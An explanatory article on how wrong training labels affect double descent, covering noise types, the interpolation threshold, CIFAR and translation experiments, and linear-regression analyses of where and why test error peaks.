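# Label noise, double descent and the cost of fitting wrong labels

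## Wrong labels, exact fitting and the error peak

Label noise means wrong labels in a machine learning model's training data. For example, a photograph of a wolf may be labeled "husky", or an X-ray of a healthy lung "pneumonia". Such mistakes are common because experts rarely label large datasets. Instead, dataset makers pay non-specialists to do it or take labels from the text around images on the web. The reported share of wrong labels in real-world datasets ranges from 8.0% to 38.5% (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020, *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*).

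A large neural network can fit all of its training labels, including the wrong ones. Very large networks often fit their training data exactly and still predict well, although statistics textbooks long treated an exact fit as a sign of a bad model. As a model grows, its error on new data can fall, rise to a peak around the size where it can just fit the training data exactly, and then fall again. Researchers call this pattern double descent, and wrong labels make the peak higher.

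### Training error, test error and exact fits

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of K classes. Training sets the classifier's parameters, its adjustable numbers, using n labelled examples. Training error is the share of those examples on which the prediction differs from the label. Test error is the same share on new examples from the same source. Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, use the statistical terms for these quantities, empirical risk and true risk, and "risk" and "error" are used interchangeably in much of the literature.

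Training a network minimizes a loss rather than the number of errors, because that number changes in jumps and gradient methods need a smooth slope to follow. The loss is most often cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. It is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. So if the recorded label is wrong and the model gives the right label a high probability, the loss is large, and training keeps pushing the model toward the wrong label.

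Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a model that has learned the true rule perfectly has a training error of 15%, and it can reach zero only by fitting the wrong labels. A model too small to fit them all can still predict the right answer for mislabelled examples. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), small networks learned modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps round, as hours do on a clock) from partly corrupted answers, and they often predicted the true answer even for the corrupted training examples.

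The traditional case against interpolation rests on bias and variance. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source and fitting the same type of model to each. Bias is the distance between the average of the resulting predictions and the truth. Variance is the scatter of the predictions around their own average. For squared error at a given input, Lafon and Thomas set out the sum as

expected error = bias² + variance + σ²,

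where σ² is the randomness in the new observation itself, which no model can predict. A model with few parameters has high bias, since it cannot represent the true rule, and low variance. Adding parameters lowers the bias and raises the variance, so test error traces a U, and the textbook advice is to stop at the bottom of it. On this account a model that interpolates noisy labels has gone much too far, because its predictions depend on which labels happened to be wrong. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, objects to the word "trade-off" here: an average of many models, or a large model with a strong preference for simple solutions, can have low bias and low variance together.

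### Kinds of label noise

The noise rate η is the share of training labels that are wrong. It does not specify which labels are wrong or how. The noise matrix T provides some of this information. Its entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i has the label j.

Under symmetric noise, every wrong class is equally likely. T has 1 − η along its diagonal and η/(K − 1) everywhere else, so with ten classes and η = 0.15, each wrong class receives about 1.7% of the labels. A typical example is a worker who knows the answer but clicks the wrong button. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) place random human slips in this category and think they are probably easy to fix.

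Class-conditional noise depends only on an example's true class. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, give the example of annotators who label wolves as huskies at a roughly constant rate, whatever the background or angle of the picture. Each row of T then has its own pattern. For example, annotators often label a wolf as a husky but hardly ever as a fish.

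With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label varies from one example to the next, even within a class. Zhu and colleagues point out that a blurry X-ray is more likely to get a wrong diagnosis than a sharp one. No single matrix describes this noise, since each example has in effect its own. Song and colleagues note that researchers have studied instance-dependent noise much less than the other types because it is complicated to model.

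Most experiments on double descent use symmetric noise, which an experimenter can inject into a clean dataset at any chosen rate. This makes results easy to compare, but it also means there is the most evidence about random mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, and the least about errors caused by ambiguous inputs, such as a blurry X-ray. Errors from ambiguous inputs are probably closer to what real datasets contain.

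### The double descent curve

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* and drew the full curve of test error against model size. The curve starts with the familiar U, in which test error falls and then rises until the interpolation threshold, the smallest model size that can fit the training data exactly. Beyond the threshold, training error stays at zero while test error falls again, in their experiments usually to below the bottom of the U.

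Belkin and colleagues' clearest demonstration used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a simple model that adds up N random features of the image, each with its own coefficient. Test error peaked at N = 10,000, one feature per training example, where the model had no predictive ability. With more features, accuracy improved dramatically and passed that of the best small model. For a network with K outputs and n training examples, the threshold for exact fitting is about n × K parameters, because the network has to match K numbers for every example. They found it there, at about 40,000 parameters, for a network with one hidden layer trained on 4,000 digit images in ten classes. By the same arithmetic, ImageNet, with about a million photographs in a thousand classes, might need a billion parameters, more than many of the networks then used on it had.

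*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak back to experiments on artificial data by Vallet and others in 1989, with theoretical results following within about a year. Those researchers varied the number of examples instead of the number of parameters, but the peak depends on the ratio of the two. Longer training can also take a model across the threshold. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) showed that when a sufficiently large network is trained for long enough, its test error can fall, rise and fall again as it comes to fit its last training labels.

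*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) gives numbers for the curve in a small worked case. The training sets have 512 examples, two classes and 20% wrong labels, and the models again add up random features. The paper measures excess risk, the error above the lowest any classifier could reach.

| Number of features | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| 64 | 0.034 |
| 528 | 0.33 |
| 4,096 | 0.099 |

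The peak sits almost exactly where the number of features equals the number of examples. It vanishes if the fit includes a small ridge penalty, which penalizes large coefficients and so stops the model from fitting every label exactly. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) base a broader criticism on results like this. They do not expect a peak under the regularization that practitioners normally use, which includes stopping training early. They suggest that this may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show one. The peak is therefore best understood as a result of training a model just large enough to fit its data until the fit is exact, and models can grow without showing it.

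### Why the error peaks at the threshold

Nakkiran and colleagues give the usual intuition. At the threshold, effectively only one model of the given size fits the training data, and forcing it to fit every wrong label badly distorts its predictions elsewhere. Past the threshold, many models fit the data exactly, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels while still predicting well. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes this geometrically: below the threshold no parameter settings give zero training error, at the threshold a thin set of them first appears, and above it the set typically grows into a space of many dimensions.

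The same difficulty arises when fitting a straight line to two points. Suppose the true value is 0 everywhere. The training set has one point at x = 0 with the correct label 0, and one at x = 0.1 with the wrong label 1. A line has two parameters, so exactly one line goes through both points. Its slope is 10, so it predicts 10 at x = 1, where the true value is 0.

Now give the model two more parameters, each multiplying a feature that equals 1 at one of the training points and 0 everywhere else. Four parameters can fit two points in infinitely many ways. Take the minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. It has an intercept of about 0.33 and a slope of about 0.07, and at x = 1 it predicts about 0.40. The wrong label is still there, fitted exactly, but most of it now sits in a spike at x = 0.1 where it does little damage. (The example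 is a kind one. Real features do not isolate single training points so neatly.)

Lafon and Thomas prove that, for linear least squares with more parameters than examples, gradient descent converges to the minimum-norm solution without an explicit requirement to do so, provided it starts from zero and takes small enough steps. Adding features makes more exact fits possible, so the minimum norm can fall. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with a curve through ten data points. Increasing the number of random features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the size of the coefficients, on a common scale, from about 695 to about 159 and made the curve visibly smoother. The argument is less rigorous for deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues call fully understanding the mechanism in these networks an important open question, and the 2026 physics review still describes a complete theory as elusive.

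### Clean and noisy test error

When some labels are wrong, "test error" can mean two things. Clean test error measures predictions against correct labels. Noisy test error measures them against labels corrupted in the same way as the training labels, and these are often the only labels a practitioner has. Published curves show one or the other, and sometimes both appear in the same paper.

For symmetric noise a short calculation connects them. Let R be the clean test error, with fresh noise on the test labels.

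1. With probability 1 − η the test label is correct, and the classifier errs at its clean rate. This contributes (1 − η)R.
2. With probability η the test label is wrong. The classifier then counts as correct only if it made a mistake and happened to land on the same wrong class, which has probability R/(K − 1). This contributes η(1 − R/(K − 1)).
3. Adding the two and collecting terms gives

noisy error = η + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × clean error.

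Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, derive a more general version that covers a family of losses. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, state the result in this form. With ten classes, η = 0.15 and a clean error of 10%, the multiplier is 1 − 0.15 × 10/9, or 0.833, and the noisy error is 0.15 + 0.083, or 23.3%. A perfect classifier would have a noisy error of 15%.

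Noisy error is a linear function of clean error, and the line slopes upward as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. A peak in one curve is then a peak in the other at the same model size, though it looks somewhat lower on the noisy scale. Toner and Storkey point out that the model with the lowest noisy error in any collection then also has the lowest clean error. Their proof does not apply to other types of noise, where a ranking by noisy error can be wrong. Noisy and clean error can also differ greatly in size. In Toner and Storkey's example, four of the eight pictures in a web-scraped set of chihuahuas are actually muffins, so a classifier that correctly tells the chihuahuas from the muffins has an accuracy of 50% against the recorded labels and 100% against the true ones.

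### Two questions

The error peak may not require label noise. Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, come close to saying that it does, arguing that double descent arises when imperfect models train on noisy data. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) partly supports them. In its experiment, a pretrained image network stayed frozen while a small add-on of adjustable size learned from 5,000 photographs with 20% symmetric noise. As the add-on grew, test loss climbed to 0.53 above its minimum. With clean labels it rose only mildly, which suggests that noise amplifies an effect already present. Nakkiran and colleagues report some peaks in image classifiers with no added noise. Their intuition allows for such peaks, because misspecification, a gap between the true rule and every rule the model can represent, could strain a model barely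 able to fit its training data just as a wrong label does.

Whether fitting wrong labels seems to do lasting harm depends on which models are compared. In the case with 512 examples, the largest model has an excess risk of 0.099, which is well below the 0.33 at the peak but almost three times that of the model with 64 features, which could not fit all the wrong labels. This is called harmful interpolation, where a model that fits the training labels exactly has clearly higher test error than one that ignores the noise. Exact fitting does not always cause this harm, since Belkin and colleagues usually found that large interpolating models outperformed the best small ones.

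The gap in test accuracy between a network trained on noisy labels and one trained on clean labels combines the effect of fitting wrong labels with the effect of having fewer correct ones. Song and colleagues show that this gap remains large at 40% symmetric noise, even with standard regularization. In that comparison, the network trained on noisy labels had 40% fewer correct labels to learn from, so it would have lost some accuracy even if it had fitted none of the wrong ones.

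## Image classifiers trained with 0 to 20 percent wrong labels

One way to test whether wrong labels cause the error peak is to change only the labels and keep the network and training schedule fixed. Nakkiran and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. They made up to 20% of the labels on the 50,000 training images wrong, trained networks of many sizes for a very long time, and measured each network's error on the other 10,000 images.

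### The runs and their results

Most of the runs used either ResNet18, a common image network with 18 layers and shortcut connections that carry signals past some of them, or a simpler convolutional network (CNN) with five layers. The CNN's first four layers slide small filters across the image, and the last turns the filters' output into a score for each class. Nakkiran and colleagues varied network size by changing a width k, with k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters in successive stages. The standard ResNet18 has k = 64. At that width, the CNN has about 1.56 million parameters and can classify over 90% of test images correctly when trained with data augmentation, which adds randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the training images.

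The ResNets trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Most of the CNNs trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 500,000 steps, or about 1,280 epochs. The main runs had no explicit regularization. The label noise was symmetric. The experimenters drew the wrong labels once, before training, so a mislabeled image kept the same wrong label in every epoch and a network could memorize it.

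The table shows where a peak appeared. It includes some translation models and CIFAR-100, which has as many photographs as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes.

| Data and network | Noise rate | Peak as size grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0% | No | No |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 5% | Yes | Not reported |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10%, 15%, 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, CNN with SGD | 0% | No | No |
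| CIFAR-10, CNN with SGD | 10%, 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, CNN with Adam | 0% | Yes | Not reported |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 0% | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10%, 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, CNN with SGD | 0% | Yes | No |
| Translation, Transformers | 0% | Yes | No |

On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the ResNets' test error fell as they got wider, levelled off around the interpolation threshold and then fell again. Adding as little as 5% label noise turned this plateau into a peak. More noise made the peak higher and moved it towards wider networks. Nothing else differed between these runs, so this is good evidence that wrong labels can produce a peak where there was none.

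### Why noise moves the peak to larger models

A count of parameters cannot explain the movement, since a network has the same number of parameters whatever its labels are. Nakkiran and colleagues instead measure size by how much a network can fit. Let A be a training procedure, meaning a network together with its optimizer and its training length. Its effective model complexity (EMC) is the largest number of examples that it can fit with almost no error:

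EMC(A) = max { n : average training error of A on n examples ≤ ε }.

The average is taken over training sets of n examples from the same source, and ε is a small tolerance, which "Deep Double Descent" sets at 0.1. Its hypothesis is that test error can peak where the EMC is about equal to the number of training examples. Longer training raises the EMC, so the same definition also covers peaks that appear during training.

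Wrong labels lower the EMC. Once a network has learned what ships look like, it can fit thousands of correctly labelled ships together. A ship labelled "frog" follows no pattern, so the network has to fit it separately, and at 20% noise there are 10,000 images like this. A ResNet just wide enough to fit 50,000 correct labels will fail to fit some of the wrong ones, so its EMC falls below 50,000 and only a wider network reaches the threshold. The height of the peak depends instead on how much the wrong labels distort the predictions of a network that can barely fit them.

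Other changes that make fitting harder also move the peak. Data augmentation, which gives the network more versions of each image to fit, moved it to wider CNNs. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, the arithmetic networks reached the threshold at larger sizes under stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Extra training images usually lower test error, but they also raise the network size at which it peaks. For some CNN widths on CIFAR-10, these two effects cancelled out, and four times as many images brought no improvement.

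EMC is more useful for describing results than for predicting them. Nakkiran and colleagues say they have no principled way to choose ε, and their value of 10% doesn't suit low noise well. At a noise rate of 5%, a network that had learned the true rule and fitted none of the wrong labels would have a training error of 5%, already within that tolerance. Their hypothesis also allows test error to rise or fall near the threshold, so it is consistent with a plateau as well as a peak.

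### Peaks with no added noise

On CIFAR-100, both the ResNets and the CNNs peaked with no added label noise, so wrong labels were not the only cause of the peak. OpenAI, where Nakkiran did part of the work as an intern, describes the peak without added noise as smaller and easy to miss, and treats adding noise as a way to amplify a general effect.

Even without added noise, however, CIFAR-100 contains mislabelled and ambiguous images, and many more of them than CIFAR-10. Stephenson and Lee (2021) left CIFAR-100 out of the experiments in *When and how epochwise double descent happens* for this reason, because they wanted to study small amounts of noise and needed a clean starting point. The CIFAR-100 peak might therefore come from label noise already in the dataset. It might also come from the difficulty of the task, since each class has only 500 training images, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.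 Training the same networks on a corrected CIFAR-100 would help separate the two explanations, but neither team did this.

Nakkiran and colleagues also trained Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to translate German into English and English into French. They used 160,000 and 200,000 sentences respectively and added no noise, but test loss still peaked as the models grew. When they trained on German-English sets of 4,000 and 18,000 sentences, some models did worse with the larger set because it had moved the peak to their size.

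All of these models were trained with 10% label smoothing, which means the training target gives the recorded next word about 90% of the probability and spreads the rest over the vocabulary. This differs from a wrong label because the recorded word is still the most probable one and there is no particular wrong word to memorize. The experiments include no Transformers trained without smoothing, so there is no comparison to show whether smoothing affects the peak. Translation also has some built-in randomness, because a German sentence usually has several good English versions. A model that reproduces the recorded version exactly is fitting the translator's arbitrary choices, which is similar to fitting noise.

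The result that may be hardest to explain by label noise alone comes from CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 with no added noise and no data augmentation. Their test error peaked with Adam but not with SGD. Both sets of runs used the same labels, relatively few of which are wrong, so the optimizer also matters, at least for whether a weak effect shows up as a peak. Nakkiran and colleagues believe that the underlying cause is misspecification, and that adding noise is one way to increase it.

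### Variance that rises and then falls

Another of their experiments suggests how wrong labels reduce accuracy. They trained five ResNets of each width with 15% label noise, drawing a new set of wrong labels for each network, and took the most common answer of the five. This improved accuracy most near the threshold, where the networks' mistakes depended on which labels happened to be wrong. Voting removes many such mistakes because the five networks don't all make the same ones.

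In the bias-variance sum, errors of this type are variance. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured variance in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*. They split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves of 25,000, trained a copy of the same network on each half, and compared the copies' outputs on test images. Half the squared distance between the outputs estimates the variance. Suppose one copy gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while the other gives each 0.5. The squared distance is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so the estimate is 0.16. They averaged over three random splits and subtracted the variance from the total error to get the squared bias.

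Bias fell steadily as the networks got wider, as the textbooks predict. Variance rose and then fell, which the textbooks do not predict. The shape of the total error depends on which of the two is larger. With the original labels, bias was usually much larger than variance, and the total simply fell. When Yang and colleagues added label noise, the variance grew until its rise outweighed the fall in bias, and the total error traced a double descent curve. (They replaced labels with a class drawn at random from all ten, including the right one, so corrupting 20% of the labels in this way makes about 18% of them wrong.)

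A simple model from the same paper shows how a hump in variance can stay hidden. It is a linear network whose first layer is random and fixed, with correct labels and far more training examples than input dimensions. Let r be the number of units in that layer divided by the number of input dimensions. With a vanishingly small ridge penalty and r no greater than 1, the results are

squared bias = (1 − r)²

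variance = r(1 − r)

total error = 1 − r.

The variance climbs to 0.25 at r = 0.5 and returns to zero at r = 1, but the total falls in a straight line because the bias falls faster than the variance rises. The total could rise only where another source of variance grew faster than this line falls, as wrong labels did in the image experiments. The CIFAR-10 plateau may likewise be a range of widths where rising variance and falling bias roughly cancel.

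This explains much of the pattern in the table. Noise enlarges a hump that exists without it, so it can create a visible peak in one setting and only raise an existing peak in another. However, Yang and colleagues do not know why variance falls again in wide networks, and call this the main unexplained mystery. They suspect that regularization reduces it. Their measurements also come from a somewhat different setting, since their main runs used a squared loss, half of the training images and weight decay.

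### Peaks over training time

During training, test error rises to a peak and then falls again only if the network is large enough. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the test error of medium-sized ResNets fell and then rose, while that of the smallest only fell. The evidence that a peak requires label noise is stronger for training time than for model size, because Nakkiran and colleagues report no peak over training time in any run without added noise, even on CIFAR-100.

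To find the noise rate at which this peak begins, Stephenson and Lee trained ResNet18s of four widths on CIFAR-10 with 0% to 10% noise, using ten random seeds per setting. They saw no peak at any width below 2.5% noise. At 2.5%, a small peak began to emerge in the wider networks, about as large as the ordinary jitter in test error, and at higher rates it was strong. At 10% noise, stopping at the first low point gave the lowest error. At lower noise rates, such as 5%, training to the end did. However, Nakkiran and colleagues report runs with 10% noise in which test error ended below its first low point, so the noise rate at which early stopping becomes the better choice probably depends on the details of training.

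Stephenson and Lee also removed the peak without cleaning the labels. At each point in training, they used an approximate formula to calculate the values that the weights of the network's last layer would eventually reach, and replaced the weights with those values. Test error was no higher than with ordinary training. They regard this as a counterexample to the EMC hypothesis, since the procedure still passes the point where it can fit the whole training set. They think the peak occurs because the network learns some informative features slowly, and these begin to help only after noise has damaged what it learned earlier.

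A peak over training time can appear even when the evaluation labels are clean. Dubost, Hong and colleagues (2021) claimed in *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing* that it appears only if both the training and evaluation labels are noisy, because they saw at most a plateau with clean evaluation labels. But apart from their opening chart, the curves that Nakkiran and colleagues published use clean test labels and still have peaks. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) also found a peak in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, where they added 30% noise to only the training labels of CIFAR-10. Their largest network learned the correctly labelled images in the first 100 epochs and the wrong labels by about epoch 7,000, while its test loss rose. The loss then fell again. Two smaller networks fitted the wrong labels about as well but showed no second descent, so fitting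 wrong labels is not enough to cause one.

The discrepancy probably arises because Dubost and colleagues plotted cross-entropy loss instead of the share of wrong answers. They used 300 training images and 300 evaluation images, all of airplanes or ships. Under symmetric noise, a peak in the error rate measured against noisy labels is also a peak in the error rate measured against clean labels. This does not hold for cross-entropy, because a confident correct answer adds a very large loss when the evaluation label is wrong.

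In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) closely followed the original training setup, training ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with Adam for 4,000 epochs at noise rates of 0%, 10% and 20%. The dip in test accuracy was deeper at 20% than at 10%, and absent without noise. They also trained a new linear classifier on the features that feed the network's last layer. This classifier was more accurate than the network itself, which is consistent with Stephenson and Lee's success in repairing the last layer alone.

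Chou and colleagues conclude that the effect results from a non-standard training recipe. That conclusion seems fair for the schedule, but less so for the noise rate. The 10% and 20% noise rates they used are within the range Song and colleagues give for real datasets, although real labeling mistakes are rarely symmetric.

### How often the peak appears in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar do not expect a peak under ordinary regularization and early stopping. They class double descent as an edge case that challenges researchers' intuitions but is not prominent in real applications. Besides the studies of language models, they cite studies of vision transformers, which apply the Transformer design to images, and these studies generally show no peak either. They credit research on double descent with prompting researchers to rethink memorization and the bias-variance trade-off, but they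 object to treating the peak as a puzzle that needs its own special explanation.

In the original experiments, many of the peaks disappeared when Nakkiran and colleagues used each network's lowest test error during training instead of its error at the end. With early stopping, the translation models reached a much lower loss, and more training sentences always helped. We would expect this from the EMC account, because a network that stops before it fits its labels never reaches the threshold. The exception was the ResNet18s on CIFAR-100 with no added noise, whose test error still peaked with early stopping.

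Regularization prevents the peak less reliably. Test error still peaked for some of the CNNs trained on noisy labels with a typical amount of weight decay, the same amount Yang and colleagues used in their main experiments. Nakkiran and colleagues also varied the weight decay for a ResNet of fixed size, with 20% label noise, and test error rose and fell in a similar way. Weight decay strong enough to prevent a network from fitting wrong labels should remove the peak, but a weaker setting can leave a large network just able to fit them, and test error is highest at that point.

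Dubost and colleagues suspect that peaks in test error during training are more common than the literature suggests, because researchers who measure test error too rarely can miss them. They found some outside the usual benchmarks, in networks that forecast epileptic seizures from recordings of brain activity. The labels came from clinicians' written notes and were noisy without anyone deliberately adding errors. Loss rose and fell again for six of the nine patients. They trained these networks using Adam with a learning rate a million times smaller than the usual default, after training failed to converge at the default.

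## Linear regression with clean labels and missing features

CIFAR-100 contains mislabelled images, so a peak in test error on it can't show whether double descent needs wrong labels. With linear regression, researchers can test this by generating data from a known rule with no label noise. They can then calculate the test error from a formula, and any peak that remains must have a cause other than wrong labels.

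### A model that can represent the true rule

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the test error of the minimum-norm solution. In their setting, each example has p numerical features, x, and a numerical label

y = x·β + noise,

where β is the list of p true coefficients and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². In the simplest version, the features are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The sum of the squared coefficients, r², is then the strength of the signal, meaning the variance in the labels that comes from the features.

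In regression, label noise adds a random amount to a number, whereas in classification it replaces one class with another. Writing two classes as +1 and −1 connects the two. If a share η of the labels is flipped, the average label shrinks to 1 − 2η times the true one, and the labels scatter around that average with variance 4η(1 − η). At η = 0.2 this variance is 0.64.

The overparameterization ratio γ is the number of parameters divided by the number of training examples, p/n. Hastie and colleagues define risk as the average squared difference between the prediction for a new example and its noise-free value. As n and p grow together at a fixed ratio, the risk approaches

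risk = σ² × γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1

risk = r² × (1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

The terms containing σ² are variance, and they grow without limit as γ approaches 1 from either side. The term containing r² is bias. With more features than examples, the training data carry no information about some combinations of coefficients. The minimum-norm solution sets those combinations to zero, which loses a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the signal on average.

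If σ² is zero, the peak disappears. The risk is then zero for every γ up to 1, because n exact equations determine p coefficients whenever n is at least p. As γ increases past 1, the risk climbs smoothly from zero towards r². So a model that can only just fit its training data still has zero risk if the labels follow a rule that it can represent.

### Hidden features act as label noise

Now suppose that the labels are still exact, but the model sees only some of the features that determine them. For example, a house's price might depend on its floor area and its location, while the dataset records only the area. Hastie and colleagues write the label as

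y = x·β + w·θ + noise,

where w stands for the hidden features and θ for their coefficients. The total signal r² now includes both sets of coefficients, and κ is the share of it that the observed features carry.

If the hidden features are independent of the observed ones, w·θ behaves like a random number with mean zero and variance r²(1 − κ). A regression on x alone cannot distinguish it from label noise. The earlier formulas therefore still apply after two substitutions:

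r² → r²κ

σ² → σ² + r²(1 − κ).

The risk also gains a constant, r²(1 − κ), because the hidden features affect new examples too and the model cannot predict their effect. The result is

risk = r²(1 − κ) + (σ² + r²(1 − κ)) × γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1

risk = r²(1 − κ) + r²κ(1 − 1/γ) + (σ² + r²(1 − κ))/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

With σ² = 0, r² = 1 and κ = 0.9, the labels are exact and the observed features carry 90% of the signal. At γ = 0.5 the risk is 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.20. At γ = 1.1 it is 0.1 + 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.18. The table compares this case with two in which no features are missing.

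| γ | Nothing hidden, no noise (signal 1) | 10% of the signal hidden, no noise | Nothing hidden, noise variance 0.1 (signal 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The last two columns differ by 0.10 in every row, the constant for the unpredictable part of new examples. Apart from this constant, hiding a tenth of the signal has the same effect as adding noise of the same variance. A model that always predicts zero has a risk of 1. With a tenth of the signal hidden, regression does worse than that near the threshold, for every γ between 0.9 and 1.125.

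Because κ is fixed here, moving down the table means training on fewer examples with the same features. When a model grows instead, the new features usually capture some of the hidden signal. Hastie and colleagues model this by letting the hidden share shrink as (1 + γ)^(−a), so a larger a makes it shrink faster. With a = 2, r² = 1 and no label noise, their formula produces a complete double descent curve. The risk falls from 1 with no features to 0.84 at γ = 1/3, grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and falls to about 0.67 at γ = 2, then slowly rises again.

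Hidden features act exactly like label noise only when they are independent of the observed ones. If location and floor area are correlated, a regression on area can predict part of the effect of location. For Gaussian features, Hastie and colleagues show that this predictable part changes the coefficients of the best available model, and only the rest acts as noise.

Inaccurate measurements of the inputs have a similar effect. In another of their models, d underlying quantities determine the label exactly, but the regression uses only p noisy measurements of them, each with as much error as signal. The effective noise variance is then d/(d + p) of the signal variance, or about 5% with 20 quantities and 400 measurements.

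With a well-chosen ridge penalty, however, the misspecified model has its lowest risk around γ = 1, where the minimum-norm solution has its highest.

### Three conditions for a peak

The formulas do not explain why the variance is largest at γ = 1. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, explain it with elementary linear algebra. Let e be the list of residuals, the amounts by which the training labels differ from the predictions of the best possible linear model. Residuals can be random noise or a fixed pattern that no linear rule captures. Apart from the bias, the fitted model's error at a test point x is

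Σ (1/s_r) × (x·v_r) × (u_r·e).

The sum runs over perpendicular directions v_r in the space of features. The singular value s_r measures how much the training examples vary along v_r. The factor x·v_r is the test point's position along v_r, and u_r·e measures how closely the residuals line up with the training examples' variation along v_r.

Test error peaks only when three conditions hold at once: the training examples barely vary along some direction, the residuals line up with that variation, and test points lie far along the same direction. The model then estimates a coefficient from very little variation, gets it wrong because of the residuals, and applies it far outside the range of its training data.

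The earlier example of a line through two points shows the arithmetic. The training points were at x = 0 and x = 0.1, the label at x = 0.1 was wrong by 1, and the line predicted 10 at x = 1 instead of 0. That training set has two directions, with singular values of about 1.42 and 0.071. The wrong label contributes about 0.71 to each. The test point's position is about 1.05 along the direction with the large singular value and 0.95 along the other. The contributions to the error are therefore

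1.05 × 0.71/1.42 ≈ 0.5 and 0.95 × 0.71/0.071 ≈ 9.5.

Nearly all of the error comes from the direction in which the two training points hardly differ.

Very small singular values are most likely at the threshold because each new training example mostly repeats directions that earlier examples already cover, and adds only a little along a new one. When n reaches p, only the final example provides variation along the last uncovered direction, and usually very little. With fewer examples, the training data have no variation in the uncovered directions, and the minimum-norm solution ignores them. Examples beyond the threshold add variation along the weak directions.

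Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account by removing each condition separately. They ran linear regressions on three public datasets (California housing, diabetes and the World Health Organization's life expectancy data) and on one synthetic dataset, varying the number of training examples. Test error spiked at the threshold in all four. They then made three changes:

- They deleted the directions whose singular values fell below a cutoff.
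- They projected the test points onto the directions in which the training examples varied most.
- They fitted a linear model to the whole dataset and replaced every label with that model's prediction, which left no residuals.

They report that each change prevented the peak on every dataset. A later version of the work, ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified*, makes the weaker claim that the first two changes shrank or removed the peak, while replacing the labels removed it.

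Replacing the labels is the most informative change here because it left the features and the threshold unchanged. It shows that the peak requires residual error, but not how much of that error was label noise, since the original labels probably combined random errors with patterns that a linear model cannot express.

Test error depends on the direction of the residuals as well as their size. ICLR Blogposts also describes training sets built by shifting the residuals towards the direction with the smallest singular value. This raised test error by one to three orders of magnitude without changing training error. Two datasets with equally noisy labels can therefore have test error peaks of very different heights, depending on which examples have the errors.

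### Dividing the variance between its causes

In ordinary linear regression, adding a parameter means adding a feature to the data. In a random-feature model, the first layer is random and fixed, and only the coefficients applied to its outputs are trained, so researchers can vary the number of parameters without changing the inputs. These models also approximate very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training.

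Their predictions depend on random draws of the training inputs, the label noise and the first-layer weights. Two teams tried to determine which of these causes the peak. Both assumed that the true rule is linear in the inputs, and both found that the variance at the threshold grows without limit as the ridge penalty goes to zero.

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, separate the sources one after another. They first hold the inputs and weights fixed and measure how much the predictions change with new label noise. Next, they average over the noise and measure the effect of new first-layer weights. They attribute the remaining variance to the choice of training inputs. The variance from noise and the variance from the weights both diverge at the threshold, while the bias and the variance from the inputs stay finite.

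Their explanation is that the model overfits both random label noise and deterministic noise, which arises because the outputs of the nonlinear first layer cannot exactly reproduce the linear rule. The deterministic noise plays the same role as the hidden features in linear regression, and it remains when every label is correct.

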